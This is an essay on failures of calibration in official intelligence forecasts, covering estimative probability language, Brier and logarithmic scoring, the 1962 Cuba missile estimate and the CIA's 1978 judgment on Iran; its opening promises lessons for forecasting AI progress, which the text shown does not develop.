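# Official forecasts that ruled outcomes out: failures of calibration in intelligence and policy, and what they teach about forecasting AI

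## How official forecasts state probability, and what it means to rule something out

An official forecast is a judgment that a public body gives to decision-makers about something they cannot know for certain, such as whether a neighbouring state will attack, whether a government will last the year, or how fast prices will rise. Intelligence services, central banks and emergency planners all write them. Most attract little notice, but a few became notorious because the people responsible ruled out an outcome, or treated it as settled, shortly before events proved them wrong. In 1978 American analysts saw no revolution under way in Iran. In 2002 they wrote that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which did not exist. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty and have erred in both directions.

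Ruling an outcome out means saying, or acting as if, it is too unlikely to be worth preparing for. An analyst who writes that something will "never" happen has ruled it out, and so has a minister who reads that a danger has a one-in-four chance of occurring and does nothing to prepare.

### Who writes the forecasts, and for whom

In the United States, the most formal product of this kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. Harold Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, calls it the most authoritative analytic product of the American agencies. In an Estimate, the agencies pool their information on one large question, judge where events are heading, and record any dissents. Ford had been acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the group of senior analysts that runs the process. The system dates from autumn 1950. That June, US intelligence had given no clear warning that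 North Korea was about to invade the South, and some months later it failed to warn that Chinese troops in North Korea were about to attack.

A senior official, a congressional committee chair or a senior military officer can request an estimate, or the National Intelligence Council can start one itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the steps as they stood around 2008. An intelligence officer writes terms of reference, which set the questions, assign the drafting and fix a timetable. A lead drafter writes a draft, experts from the agencies comment on it, and agency representatives meet to settle the wording. The CIA's clandestine service checks the sources. The draft then goes to a board of senior agency representatives under the Director of National Intelligence, and from there to the requester, the president, senior policymakers and members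 of Congress. The process can take two weeks or, as with the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, seventeen months.

Ford denies that US policy at any one time rests directly on these documents, and he thinks an able officer talking to a policymaker face to face often has more effect than they do.

In Britain, analysts in the Joint Intelligence Organisation usually write the assessments. The Joint Intelligence Committee, made up of senior representatives from across government, reviews and endorses them so that ministers and senior officials receive one agreed view.

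The process by which US intelligence agencies agree on a common assessment has weakened since 2025. Officials told Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *‘Little lily pads’*, that the CIA stopped co-authoring the National Intelligence Council's assessments that year, and that none of the council's assessments has focused on the war in Iran. In July 2026 The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* described a "wholesale hollowing out" of the council, which had lost about twenty people. The agencies dispute this account. A CIA spokesperson said that the agency "participates fully", and an official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) said that output remained close to its historic trend. One official said in a fuller version of the Reuters story, excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured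 Under Trump*, that the CIA has recently begun to co-author some assessments again.

### Words for odds

Officials can agree on a text without agreeing on what it means. Sherman Kent's 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability* describes how he learned this. Kent sat on the board that approved the CIA's estimates and later led the office that produced them. In March 1951 the board issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Kent what odds he and his colleagues had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members the same question. They had all worked on the sentence and accepted it, but their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

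Ten years later, President Kennedy received a similar phrase while deciding whether to authorise the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which Cuban exiles would try to topple Fidel Castro. He asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, to evaluate the plan. They privately put its chance of success at about 30 percent, but in writing they told him only that it had "a fair chance of success". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the report, later said that he and his colleagues expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable, and afterwards resented that his advisers had not expressed their doubt more clearly. Friedman, Baker and colleagues retell the episode in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, drawing on a 1979 book by Peter Wyden.

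This account relies on what participants said after a humiliating defeat, and nobody can show that Kennedy would have rejected a plan labelled as having a 30 percent chance of success. Still, the misunderstanding could have arisen without bad faith on either side, because the writer replaced a number with a word that has two ordinary meanings.

Kent's remedy was a chart, which he drew up with a colleague, Max Foster. They first tried to attach odds to each of eleven phrases, but gave up because such fine distinctions were too much for both the evidence and the reader. They started again from the numbers and settled on five bands between certainty and impossibility. Colleagues Kent called the "poets" resisted, and one told him that he was giving language a bogus precision. Kent dropped the idea of printing the chart in every estimate. Governments adopted such scales much later, and those now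 in force, in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), look much like his.

| Kent's chart, published 1964 | United States, current | United Kingdom, current |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 7%, give or take 5 | Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0 to about 5% |
| (no term) | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% |
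| Probably not: 30%, give or take 10 | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 50%, give or take 10 | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% |
| Probable: 75%, give or take 12 | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% |
| (no term) | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 93%, give or take 6 | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% |

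Both current scales appear to be unchanged. In July 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' running list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still dated the American standards to 2015 and showed no replacement. In June 2026, the UK government page showed no updates since March 2025.

Two features of the table matter for anyone who reads official forecasts. Neither current scale has a word for zero. The lowest American band starts at 1 percent and the lowest British one just above nothing, so an analyst who keeps to the scale cannot say that an event is impossible. And "unlikely" is a long way from "no": it leaves a chance of at least one in five on all three scales. Kent felt the need to spell this out. If an estimate called it unlikely that Castro would try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, he wrote, readers should understand a chance of around 25 percent that Castro would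 do just that. (His own chart centres the term on 30. Even its inventor was a little loose with it.)

Likelihood also differs from confidence, which describes how good the grounds for a judgment are. Friedman and colleagues give the example that one can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The rules on stating confidence go back to a 2004 law. According to the National Intelligence University, Congress passed it partly in reaction to the Iraq estimate.

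The UK government argues against stating a single number because most intelligence judgments do not come from quantitative data, and "55%" would look more exact than it is. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst argues for even less precision, with four bands in place of seven. The analyst reports that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the official scale. Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics to match the official words, and found that the rounding consistently made them less accurate. Their forecasters were mostly outsiders answering well-defined questions, so the result may not hold for a classified estimate of a foreign leader's intentions. But it is evidence against the claim that finer distinctions are only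 noise.

### Four ways of ruling something out

A forecaster can rule out an outcome by explicitly giving it a probability of zero, either as a number or with a word such as "impossible". This is rare in intelligence work because the scales have no term for it. Under the standard rule for revising probabilities, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds by a factor that reflects the new evidence. Odds of zero stay at zero after any such multiplication, so a forecaster who means the zero literally can never revise it, whatever the evidence.

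Categorical sentences such as "Leader Y will not fall from power", which state no probability at all, are far more common. A writer in The Cipher Brief had a manager who called these "hammer judgments" and told analysts to avoid them. In an example from Kent, a briefing officer reports a new airfield where the only aircraft are military. The evidence is circumstantial but makes the case about 90 percent of the way, so the officer calls the place "almost certainly" a military airfield to show that some doubt remains. A writer who drops the qualifier to get a cleaner sentence tells the reader that there is no doubt. The phrase "we believe that … not" is even riskier. Kent listed it as a synonym for "probably not", which on his chart leaves a chance of about 30 percent, but a busy reader could easily skip "we believe" and notice only the "not".

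In other cases the analyst states a real chance, but the reader treats "unlikely" as "no" when making the decision. Whether this is a mistake depends on the stakes. Suppose preparing costs C and would entirely prevent a loss of L if the event occurred. Preparing is worthwhile whenever the probability of the event exceeds C divided by L. If the loss from a surprise attack would be a hundred times the cost of an alert, a 2 percent chance is enough to justify the alert. A reader who treats 25 percent as "no" has then made a very large error, even if the analyst's figure was perfect.

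Finally, an outcome can be left out, neither denied nor given a probability, because nobody has raised it. Kent admitted that he and his colleagues left what they took to be sheer impossibilities out of their estimates: "these we did not bother to state at all". A reader cannot tell such an omission from an oversight. The terms of reference can have the same effect, since an estimate seldom answers a question they do not contain. In a memorandum on North Korean capabilities issued on 19 June 1950, days before North Korea invaded the South, the CIA judged that the North was strong enough to capture Seoul. According to Ford, a few junior analysts wanted a serious warning of possible invasion, but their seniors confined the text to capabilities and left out intentions.

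Planners cannot list everything, and they omit some scenarios under a stated rule. According to a British government document on the National Security Risk Assessment, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a scenario can generally enter the assessment if there is evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of it in the coming year. That threshold is thousands of times lower than any probability the word "unlikely" conveys. Such a system is therefore weaker at the earlier step, when someone has to think of the scenario and estimate its probability, than at the cut-off itself.

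### Scoring a probability

Judging whether forecasters rule out too much requires looking at many forecasts together. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10 percent chance, about one in ten of them happens. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. In a town where it rains one day in ten, someone who forecasts a 10 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Overconfidence means giving probabilities more extreme than the record justifies, such as 1 percent for events that happen one time in ten. Underconfidence means giving probabilities closer to 50 percent than the record justifies.

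The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average, over all events, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who says 50 percent for everything scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is zero if that probability was 100 percent and infinite if it was 0 percent.

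Suppose an agency gives each of 100 events a 1 percent chance, and ten of them happen. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.99², or 0.9801, for each of the ten and 0.01², or 0.0001, for each of the other ninety. The gaps total 9.81, so the Brier score, which is their average, is 0.098. If the agency had said 10 percent every time, the squared gaps would have been 0.81 and 0.01, and the score would have been 0.090. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for each of the ten events is 4.61 at 1 percent and 2.30 at 10 percent.

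| Probability for each of the 100 events | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.36 |

Both scores rank 10 percent first because they are built so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. But they differ sharply in how much they penalize other answers. An agency that said 1 percent, understating the danger tenfold, does only 9 percent worse than the ideal on the Brier score, but 44 percent worse on the logarithmic one. The Brier penalty for miscalibration is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency, here 0.09² or 0.0081, wherever on the scale the gap lies. Forecasts of zero and 20 percent are both ten points off, so they receive the same penalty. The agency that said 1 percent therefore does better on the Brier score than a more cautious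 one that said 20, but worse on the logarithmic score.

The logarithmic score, or calibration in the lowest band alone, is therefore a better test of whether officials rule things out too readily, since a respectable Brier score can hide that fault. But if a single event happens after a forecast of zero, the logarithmic score makes the whole record infinitely bad, however good the rest of it was. Evaluators have to replace zeros with some small number, so the result depends heavily on the number they choose. In the example, reading "0%" as 0.1 percent gives a score of 0.69, and reading it as 0.01 percent gives 0.92. Both the Brier and logarithmic scores also count a missed war the same as a missed by-election unless the evaluator adds weights for the stakes.

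Official probability words are also harder to score, because someone must first convert them into numbers. If an event happens after an American analyst called it "unlikely", which officially means a probability of 20 to 45 percent, the squared error is 0.64 if the word is read as 20 percent and 0.30 if it is read as 45 percent.

### What a single miss can prove

If an event happens after a forecast of zero, the forecast was wrong. A single outcome can't refute any other probability except 100 percent. Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 5 percent chance happen one time in twenty, and over twenty independent forecasts of this kind, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the events will happen. An agency whose 5 percent events never happened would have reason to suspect that its estimates were too high.

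A single miss is still evidence against the forecaster. Suppose the forecaster gave an event a 5 percent chance, a critic thinks the right figure was 50 percent, and the event happens. The critic's figure made the event ten times as probable, so a neutral observer should shift the odds between them by a factor of ten in the critic's favor. An observer who started out trusting the forecaster nine to one would end up close to undecided. Repeated forecasts settle such disputes. If the events are independent, four or more of twenty 5-percent events will happen less than 2 percent of the time, and the ten surprises in a hundred from the scoring example would come up less than once in ten million trials if 1 percent had been right.

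People rarely judge famous failures this way. They judge them one at a time, already knowing the outcome. After an attack, they notice the reports that pointed to it and forget the reports that pointed elsewhere, which the analysts had to weigh equally at the time. Ford describes the evidence before the event as almost always scarce, ambiguous and full of gaps. Hindsight also affects how people read a forecast's wording. After a surprise, critics remember "unlikely" as a denial, while the analysts who wrote it remember it as a warning, and vague wording is consistent with both. It is fairer to ask what probability the evidence supported at the time, and how often similar evidence had been a false alarm.

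The failures that people remember are also an unrepresentative sample. American agencies produced some 1,500 estimates between 1950 and 1973, by a count that the Council on Foreign Relations cites. If each had contained one judgment giving an event a 5 percent chance, and every one of those figures had been exactly right, about 75 of the events would still have happened. Those 75 could be written up as intelligence failures, while nobody would write about the 1,425 events that did not happen. False alarms leave less to investigate than disasters do, and a warning that leads a government to deter an attack will look afterwards like a false alarm. Inquiries into well-known failures can therefore show in detail how a judgment went wrong, including who misread whom and which question nobody asked, but not how often officials go wrong. To measure that, someone has to collect and score every forecast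 an agency made, including the unremarkable ones that came true, as researchers have done with Canadian intelligence reports.

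## Cuba, September 1962: the estimate that Soviet missiles were unlikely

On 19 September 1962 the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, on the Soviet arms arriving in Cuba. They judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles on the island. Equipment for such missiles had probably landed there about eleven days earlier. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed a launch site, and the crisis that followed brought the two countries close to war.

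Washington knew about the Soviet build-up in Cuba but had to work out its purpose. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), written for the CIA's director a month after the photographs, reconstructs what happened. The first ships arrived in late July. By 9 August the CIA had counted 32 vessels and believed that at least half carried arms. On 29 August a U-2 found at least seven sites for the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile.

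### The argument of the estimate

The analysts began with Soviet motives. They wrote in their conclusions, reprinted in *CIA Documents on the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962* (McAuliffe, 1992), that Moscow valued Cuba mainly for political reasons. They inferred that the arms were there to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought the Soviets "evidently" understood that an offensive base might provoke the invasion Moscow wanted to deter.

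The analysts thought Moscow might be "tempted" to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles, which it could still call defensive. They said its decision would depend on whether it thought it could do so without an American military reaction.

Medium- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles came last. The analysts granted that these would bring Moscow "considerable military advantage". Lehman quotes their reasons from the body of the estimate, which were that the Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles and that missiles in Cuba could supplement them and hit targets its submarines could not reach. But the analysts also wrote that Moscow had never placed such missiles outside its own territory, even in its Eastern European satellites, and that Soviet leaders "would almost certainly estimate" that they could not put them in Cuba without provoking a dangerous American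 reaction. They concluded that a missile base would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and with Soviet policy as they then understood it. They thought a submarine base more likely.

### How much doubt the text kept

The analysts attached no probability word to the missiles in their conclusions. They called the deployment "incompatible" with past Soviet practice and with their own reading of Soviet policy. Either could change, so the word was weaker than the denial it sounds like. In the body of the estimate, they added that the contingency "must be examined carefully".

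Readers turned this into several different judgments. A day before the approval, CIA headquarters summed up the draft in a cable, calling the missiles "unlikely" unless Soviet policy changed radically. The cable now appears as the State Department's *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18* (the title reverses sender and recipient). Sherman Kent, whose office had drafted the estimate, later defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article for the CIA's in-house journal, where he described the judgment once as "unlikely" and once as "highly unlikely". Lehman, summarizing the estimate, called a missile base "most improbable". "Unlikely" means a 20 to 40 percent chance on Kent's own chart, and "highly unlikely" means 10 to 20 percent on the current British scale.

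The estimate's reasoning implies an even lower probability. If "almost certainly" means 93 percent, as in Kent's chart, there was a 7 percent chance that Soviet leaders expected to put missiles in Cuba without provoking a dangerous reaction. If they would act only in that case, the chance of missiles was at most 7 percent. The chance could be higher only if Moscow might expect a dangerous reaction and go ahead anyway, as the CIA's director thought it might.

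### McCone's cables from France

On 10 August, John McCone told colleagues that Moscow might put medium-range missiles in Cuba and justify them by pointing to American missile bases in Italy and Turkey. He raised the possibility again on 21 August with the secretaries of state and defense and briefed President Kennedy the next day. He then left Washington on his honeymoon and did not return until 23 September. His deputy, General Marshall Carter, ran the agency and sent him a daily cable.

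On 4 September Carter reported that eight or nine anti-aircraft sites were going up at "crash" speed. McCone replied on 7 September that he had a "hunch" about portable short-range missiles that could hit the southeastern United States, which was close to what the estimate would allow. On 10 September he went further, saying it was difficult to "rationalize" such costly defences, according to the CIA's compilation of the cables. He suspected they were meant to hide something offensive, such as medium-range missiles, which the Soviets would install once the anti-aircraft missiles could keep American planes away. He asked the Board of National Estimates, the senior panel that Kent chaired, to study the motive.

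According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Carter replied on 11 September that the board still found other explanations more reasonable. McCone repeated his warning on 13 and 16 September. Carter cabled him the approved conclusions on the 19th, and McCone objected to the sentence about risk on the 20th. He argued that Moscow might take an unexpected risk to get a missile base, because the base would give it a strong "trading position" in every other dispute.

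McCone was right about the missiles, but his evidence was weaker than his record suggests. The Soviet Union had also supplied or promised SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles to Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, where they hid no ballistic missiles. The original Indonesian contract covered 14 sites, and by 8 September the CIA had counted 12 or 13 in Cuba. A deployment of this size was therefore to be expected whether or not Moscow meant to send anything else.

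McCone was also wrong about the order of events. He expected the missiles to come after the air defences were complete, but the first missile equipment had probably landed before he sent the cable of 10 September. Senior officials in Washington shared his assumption. Lehman found no record of anyone pressing for flights over the defended areas until 4 October, when McCone did so.

The estimate carried no dissents, so readers could not learn from it that John McCone, the CIA director, suspected the Soviets would put missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and his advisers had heard this from him in August, but the staff who handled the daily reports did not know that anyone senior had taken the idea seriously.

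### What happened to the reports from the ground

People in Cuba saw the missiles arrive. Readers can use Lehman's study to compare what was happening on the island with what the agency knew.

| 1962 | In Cuba | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or 8 September | The ship *Omsk* docks, probably with the first large pieces of medium-range missile equipment | |
| 12 September | An observer in Havana sees a convoy carrying long, canvas-covered objects | |
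| 15 September | The *Poltava* brings a second shipment | |
| About 17 September | The first convoys probably reach San Cristóbal, in the west; another observer sees one on its way | |
| 19 September | | The agencies approve the estimate |
| 21 September | | The CIA circulates the Havana sighting |
| 27 September | | The second sighting arrives |
| 1–3 October | | Analysts list San Cristóbal as a suspected missile site and ask for photographs |
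| 9 October | | A White House committee recommends a flight; Kennedy approves it |
| 14 October | A U-2 photographs the site | |
| 16 October | | Carter briefs Kennedy |

Agents had to report in secret writing, which took days, and refugees could report only after leaving Cuba. The analysts also had good reason to distrust these reports. CIA files held 211 reports of missile activity in Cuba from before 1962, all of them false or mistaken. Hundreds of reports of Soviet weapons had come in before the Soviet Union sent Cuba any. Once anti-aircraft missiles did arrive, untrained observers could easily mistake them for larger missiles. Given these difficulties, the analysts did well to identify two genuine sightings within about a week of receiving the second.

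Hardly anyone outside the analysts' circle learned of it. Around mid-August the CIA had told its current-intelligence staff, who wrote the daily reports, to publish no report of missile bases until the government's photo interpreters had checked it. In September the agency heads went further and barred intelligence publications from carrying anything on offensive weapons in Cuba without their approval. Kennedy had publicly distinguished defensive from offensive weapons there, and they feared that a leak would limit his choices. The president's daily digest was formally exempt, but its writers took most of their Cuban news from a summary that the ban covered.

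The analysts were therefore waiting for photographs and did not know that none were coming. A Soviet protest over one U-2 flight and the loss of another over China had made officials nervous. At a White House meeting on 10 September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to long flights over Cuba. The planners replaced them with four short ones that kept away from known anti-aircraft sites, and bad weather delayed their completion until 7 October. Few if any of the analysts working on Cuba had the clearance to know the routes.

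Lehman, a CIA officer judging his own agency, estimated that without the ban Kennedy might at best have heard about San Cristóbal slightly more than a week sooner. In a covering note, Lehman said he had tried to "write around the President's role" in the pages on the ban, which suggests that Kennedy had more to do with it than Lehman acknowledged in the study.

### Kent's defence

Kent conceded that the estimate "came down on the wrong side" but denied that the analysts had reasoned badly. His case rests on several premises, some of which could be true even if others are false.

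Kent wrote that no evidence of the missiles existed when the agencies approved the estimate on 19 September. The CIA's Inspector General later found eight reports that could be linked to offensive weapons. Kent thought two or three of them should have "stopped the clock", but none of those had arrived by that date. Lehman's dates support his account. More photography would not have helped either, since Lehman thought the equipment at San Cristóbal could not have been photographed before 17 September.

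Kent also claimed that the analysts had weighed the available evidence with open minds. Lehman disagreed. He found that they had given too little weight to the pace of the deliveries and to the strong likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. They were still thinking of the slower arms programmes in Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia, even though there was already good evidence that Cuba did not fit that pattern.

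The defence rests mainly on precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier confrontations, and Kent wrote that this record "shouted out its negative" when the analysts asked whether Moscow would gamble in Cuba. But in August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands over West New Guinea, Soviet crews had taken six submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command, risking a clash with an American ally over something less than a vital interest. Lehman thought the danger was far smaller than in Cuba, so the episode was not a sign that missiles were coming, but it weakened the premise that Moscow avoided such risks.

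Kent then argued that events had partly vindicated the analysts, who had correctly expected a strong American reaction, while Khrushchev had misjudged the United States. He was right, but the analysts had to predict what Moscow would do, and that depended on how Soviet leaders thought the United States would react, whether or not they were correct. Kent listed reasons they might have thought American resolve was weakening: the failure at the Bay of Pigs, the acceptance of the Berlin Wall, and setbacks in Laos. All were public knowledge before September 1962. The CIA later took the idea seriously, and the foreword to its staff study *Cuba 1962* (1964) mentions a companion survey of why Moscow had expected the Cuban venture to involve only a low degree of risk.

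Critics told Kent that his staff should have tried harder to think like the Soviets. He found this insulting, because his staff did little else. He described another intelligence service that had set up a mock Kremlin, staffed partly with former Communists, who produced flawless Marxist solutions that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. His own method assumed that a foreign leader is sane, consults advisers, knows his country's interests and is well informed. He wrote that no estimator can be expected to foresee the result when those conditions fail, and that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

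Kent also wondered whether the Kremlin trusted stolen documents more than its own ambassador's reports, and he proposed questioning defectors to find out. So in 1964 he still did not know whether Soviet leaders were well informed, although the estimate had relied on the assumption that they were. Assuming that they would see the dangers as Washington did is an example of what analysts call mirror-imaging.

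Kent gave two reasons for not correcting the estimate before 14 October. The new reports would have justified only softer wording and a note about a possible threat, and policymakers were already receiving the same information as current intelligence. The second reason is hard to reconcile with Lehman's account. The CIA had circulated some raw reports, and a photograph of crated Soviet bombers reached the president's digest on 11 October. But the analysts' suspicion about San Cristóbal, which mattered far more, had not appeared in any intelligence publication.

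Kent also warned that an estimator who refuses to commit himself is no help to a planner, and that one who always predicts the worst will either be ignored or frighten the government into a bad decision. Both warnings are sound, but they leave out the option of stating a modest probability that the missiles would be deployed, which is surprising because Kent had drawn up the chart of odds himself.

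### When past caution is a good guide

A government's past restraint shows how it judged past opportunities. If it gains G when a move succeeds and loses L when the move fails, it should act when it thinks the chance of success is greater than L divided by (G + L). With a loss of 10 and a gain of 2, it needs a chance above 83 percent. If the gain rises to 8, it needs a chance above only 56 percent. A government that had turned down every earlier gamble could therefore take one with a larger gain without becoming bolder.

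The Soviet satellite states were a weak precedent because a medium-range missile could reach the United States from Cuba but not from Poland. The analysts described this added advantage accurately, but they still treated Soviet restraint elsewhere as strong evidence about Cuba, where restraint meant giving up more.

The analysts were right to give great weight to the enormous possible loss. If L is 1,000, a gain of 8 requires a 99 percent chance of success, and a gain of 2 requires almost the same, so a larger prize should hardly tempt a cautious government when failure could mean nuclear war. The decision then depends almost entirely on how likely Soviet leaders thought they were to succeed. Secrecy could raise that likelihood, as McCone saw, because Washington might find it harder to react to missiles that were already in place. The analysts had little direct evidence of what Moscow believed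 on this point, yet they wrote "almost certainly" when describing it.

The analysts had no confirmed sighting and had seen years of false reports, so they could defend a probability well below even, but not near-certainty about Soviet expectations. A stated chance of one in five would have fitted the word "unlikely" and given officials a reason to question the gap in flights over western Cuba. It is uncertain whether they would have acted on it. Kent doubted that even a revised estimate in early October would have changed their decisions, and Lehman found no sign that anyone had cited the original estimate to argue against flights. It is also hard to generalise from McCone's success, because he gave no odds and one correct hunch does not show how often his others were wrong.

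## Iran, 1978: the judgment that no revolution was under way

*Iran After the Shah*, a CIA paper issued in August 1978, stated in its preface that Iran was "not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation" and that discontent with the Shah's tight control of politics was not a current threat to the government. The Shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was a close American ally who had been on the throne for more than thirty years. Less than five months later he left the country for good, and in February 1979 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had returned from exile, took power.

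The sentence gave no probability. Newspapers quoted it widely and attributed it to a National Intelligence Estimate, but Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, trace it to the preface of this less formal paper, which analysts had completed in early summer. The paper was about the prospect of an orderly succession and was not designed to deal with the unrest of 1978. Apparently nobody asked whether the CIA should still issue it in late August.

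Moscow had hidden its missiles from the analysts who worked on Cuba, but the Iranian revolution built up largely in public over more than a year, and the agencies were drafting an estimate on Iran for much of that time. A lack of warning time therefore explains this mistake less well. The CIA soon commissioned an inquiry. In *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, Byrne (2019) writes that Robert Bowie requested it. Bowie ran the agency's analytic branch, then called the National Foreign Assessment Center. The principal author was Robert Jervis, a political scientist working there as a consultant. His co-author, John Devlin, accepted some responsibility for the weaknesses of an earlier CIA paper on Iran. They examined how analysts had used the information they had, but not how well the government had collected it.

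### Forecasts during a year of protest

In January 1978 police in Qom panicked and fired into demonstrators. Iranians commemorate the dead on the fortieth day, and for several months new protests followed roughly every forty days. June was quiet, but trouble resumed in late July.

| Date | In Iran | American judgments |
|---|---|---|
| November 1977 | Students demonstrate in Tehran and the provinces | CIA: the Shah has an excellent chance of ruling well into the next decade |
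| February 1978 | Rioters fill the streets of Tabriz | Embassy: the government has not yet used its full range of controls |
| Late August | After a cinema fire kills some 400 people, the Shah appoints a prime minister to conciliate the clergy | CIA: the situation is not even "prerevolutionary" |
| 4–8 September | Crowds march in Tehran; the Shah imposes martial law in 12 cities; troops kill some 300 protesters | Draft estimate, 6 September: the chance that riots will grow out of control is relatively small |
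| Late September | Relative calm | State Department draft: the Shah is not in immediate danger, but may not survive 18 to 24 months |
| October | Strikes spread to the oil industry | |
| 6–9 November | The Shah appoints a military government | CIA: he has greatly reduced his chance of keeping his former powers |
| 16 January 1979 | The Shah leaves | |

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the military, was the most confident. According to Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*, the agency expected in September that the Shah would "remain actively in power over the next ten years". The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research was more pessimistic. On 11 September it proposed a dissenting footnote to the draft estimate, doubting that the Shah could suppress urban violence without substantial force, which might enlarge the opposition and strain the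 army's loyalty. But in its paper of 29 September, the bureau still placed the danger much too far in the future.

The most pessimistic official was Henry Precht, who ran the State Department's Iran desk and worked outside the intelligence community. According to Byrne, his superiors and British officials thought his October forecast was badly wrong.

Byrne also describes the September draft estimate as gloomy, because it acknowledged that the dynasty might not last the next several months without major concessions. The passages that Devlin and Jervis quote are much more reassuring. A reader could have taken either message from the draft, which the agencies never finished.

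### What the analysts believed and knew

Most CIA analysts started out believing that the Shah was strong and his opponents were weak and divided. They had good reason to believe this, because he had a large and loyal army and had put down religious protests by force in 1963. American estimates in the late 1950s and early 1960s had given him little chance of surviving, but he had stayed in power. Analysts who knew this record were slow to predict his fall again, much as years of false missile reports had made the Cuba analysts sceptical of true ones.

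They did expect serious trouble, but not until the mid-1980s, when they thought oil revenues would decline and the Shah would be preparing to hand over to his son. According to Kitchens's *Crisis and Intelligence*, a case study the CIA later released, the agencies had concluded in 1975 that the regime was rigid and fragile and would probably collapse under a shock or sustained pressure. Such pressure came in 1978, but Devlin and Jervis found no CIA paper from the whole period whose main subject was whether anyone could overthrow the regime.

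American officials knew very little about ordinary Iranians. Embassy staff dealt mostly with a Westernised elite, and the few opponents of the Shah they met usually came from it too. No American official had asked a rank-and-file protester about his grievances. The CIA did not know what Khomeini was saying in the recorded messages that circulated inside Iran. The agency gave domestic politics a low priority because the country seemed stable, and so it learned little that might have made it doubt that stability. In retrospect, millions of Iranians hated the Shah, but Devlin and Jervis found the word "hate" only once in the official documents, in a report that another ayatollah hated Khomeini.

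The US government did have some useful reporting. The State Department's morning summary noted on 29 January 1978 that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, according to the House Intelligence subcommittee's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence*. One embassy report that Byrne reproduces named Khomeini as the movement's symbolic leader and stressed how deeply Islam shaped most Iranians' lives. But the embassy sent much of its background reporting as airgrams, which had low priority and seldom reached senior officials.

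Devlin and Jervis describe the group of CIA analysts working on Iran as small, and it was also isolated. The political analysts seldom spoke to the agency's own economists, to academics or to Precht, and they had no secure telephones at hand, which restricted what they could say to other departments. Colleagues generally deferred to the senior political analyst, who knew the country and its language very well, so nobody made him defend his assumptions. Several of the political analysts recalled reinforcing one another's belief that the Shah would survive.

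The analysts' main outlet was a daily bulletin of short news items. In several items in mid-September they implied that the Shah would fail to win over the moderate clergy, but they did not say so outright in any of them, and a busy reader saw the items one day at a time. The draft estimate did little to make their view clearer. In July it said that "all significant elements" of the power structure supported the Shah, "sometimes without great enthusiasm". By September "all" had become "most" and "sometimes" had become "often". Only someone who compared the two drafts would have noticed the growing doubt.

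### Why the Shah's restraint looked reassuring

The optimistic forecasts relied heavily on the belief that the Shah would use force if matters became serious. Almost everyone shared this belief, including many journalists and some of the Shah's enemies. As protests grew through the spring and summer, he wavered between force and concessions, and observers took his restraint as a sign that he still felt safe and that matters were not yet serious. Devlin and Jervis identify this inference as one reason the analysts underestimated the protests.

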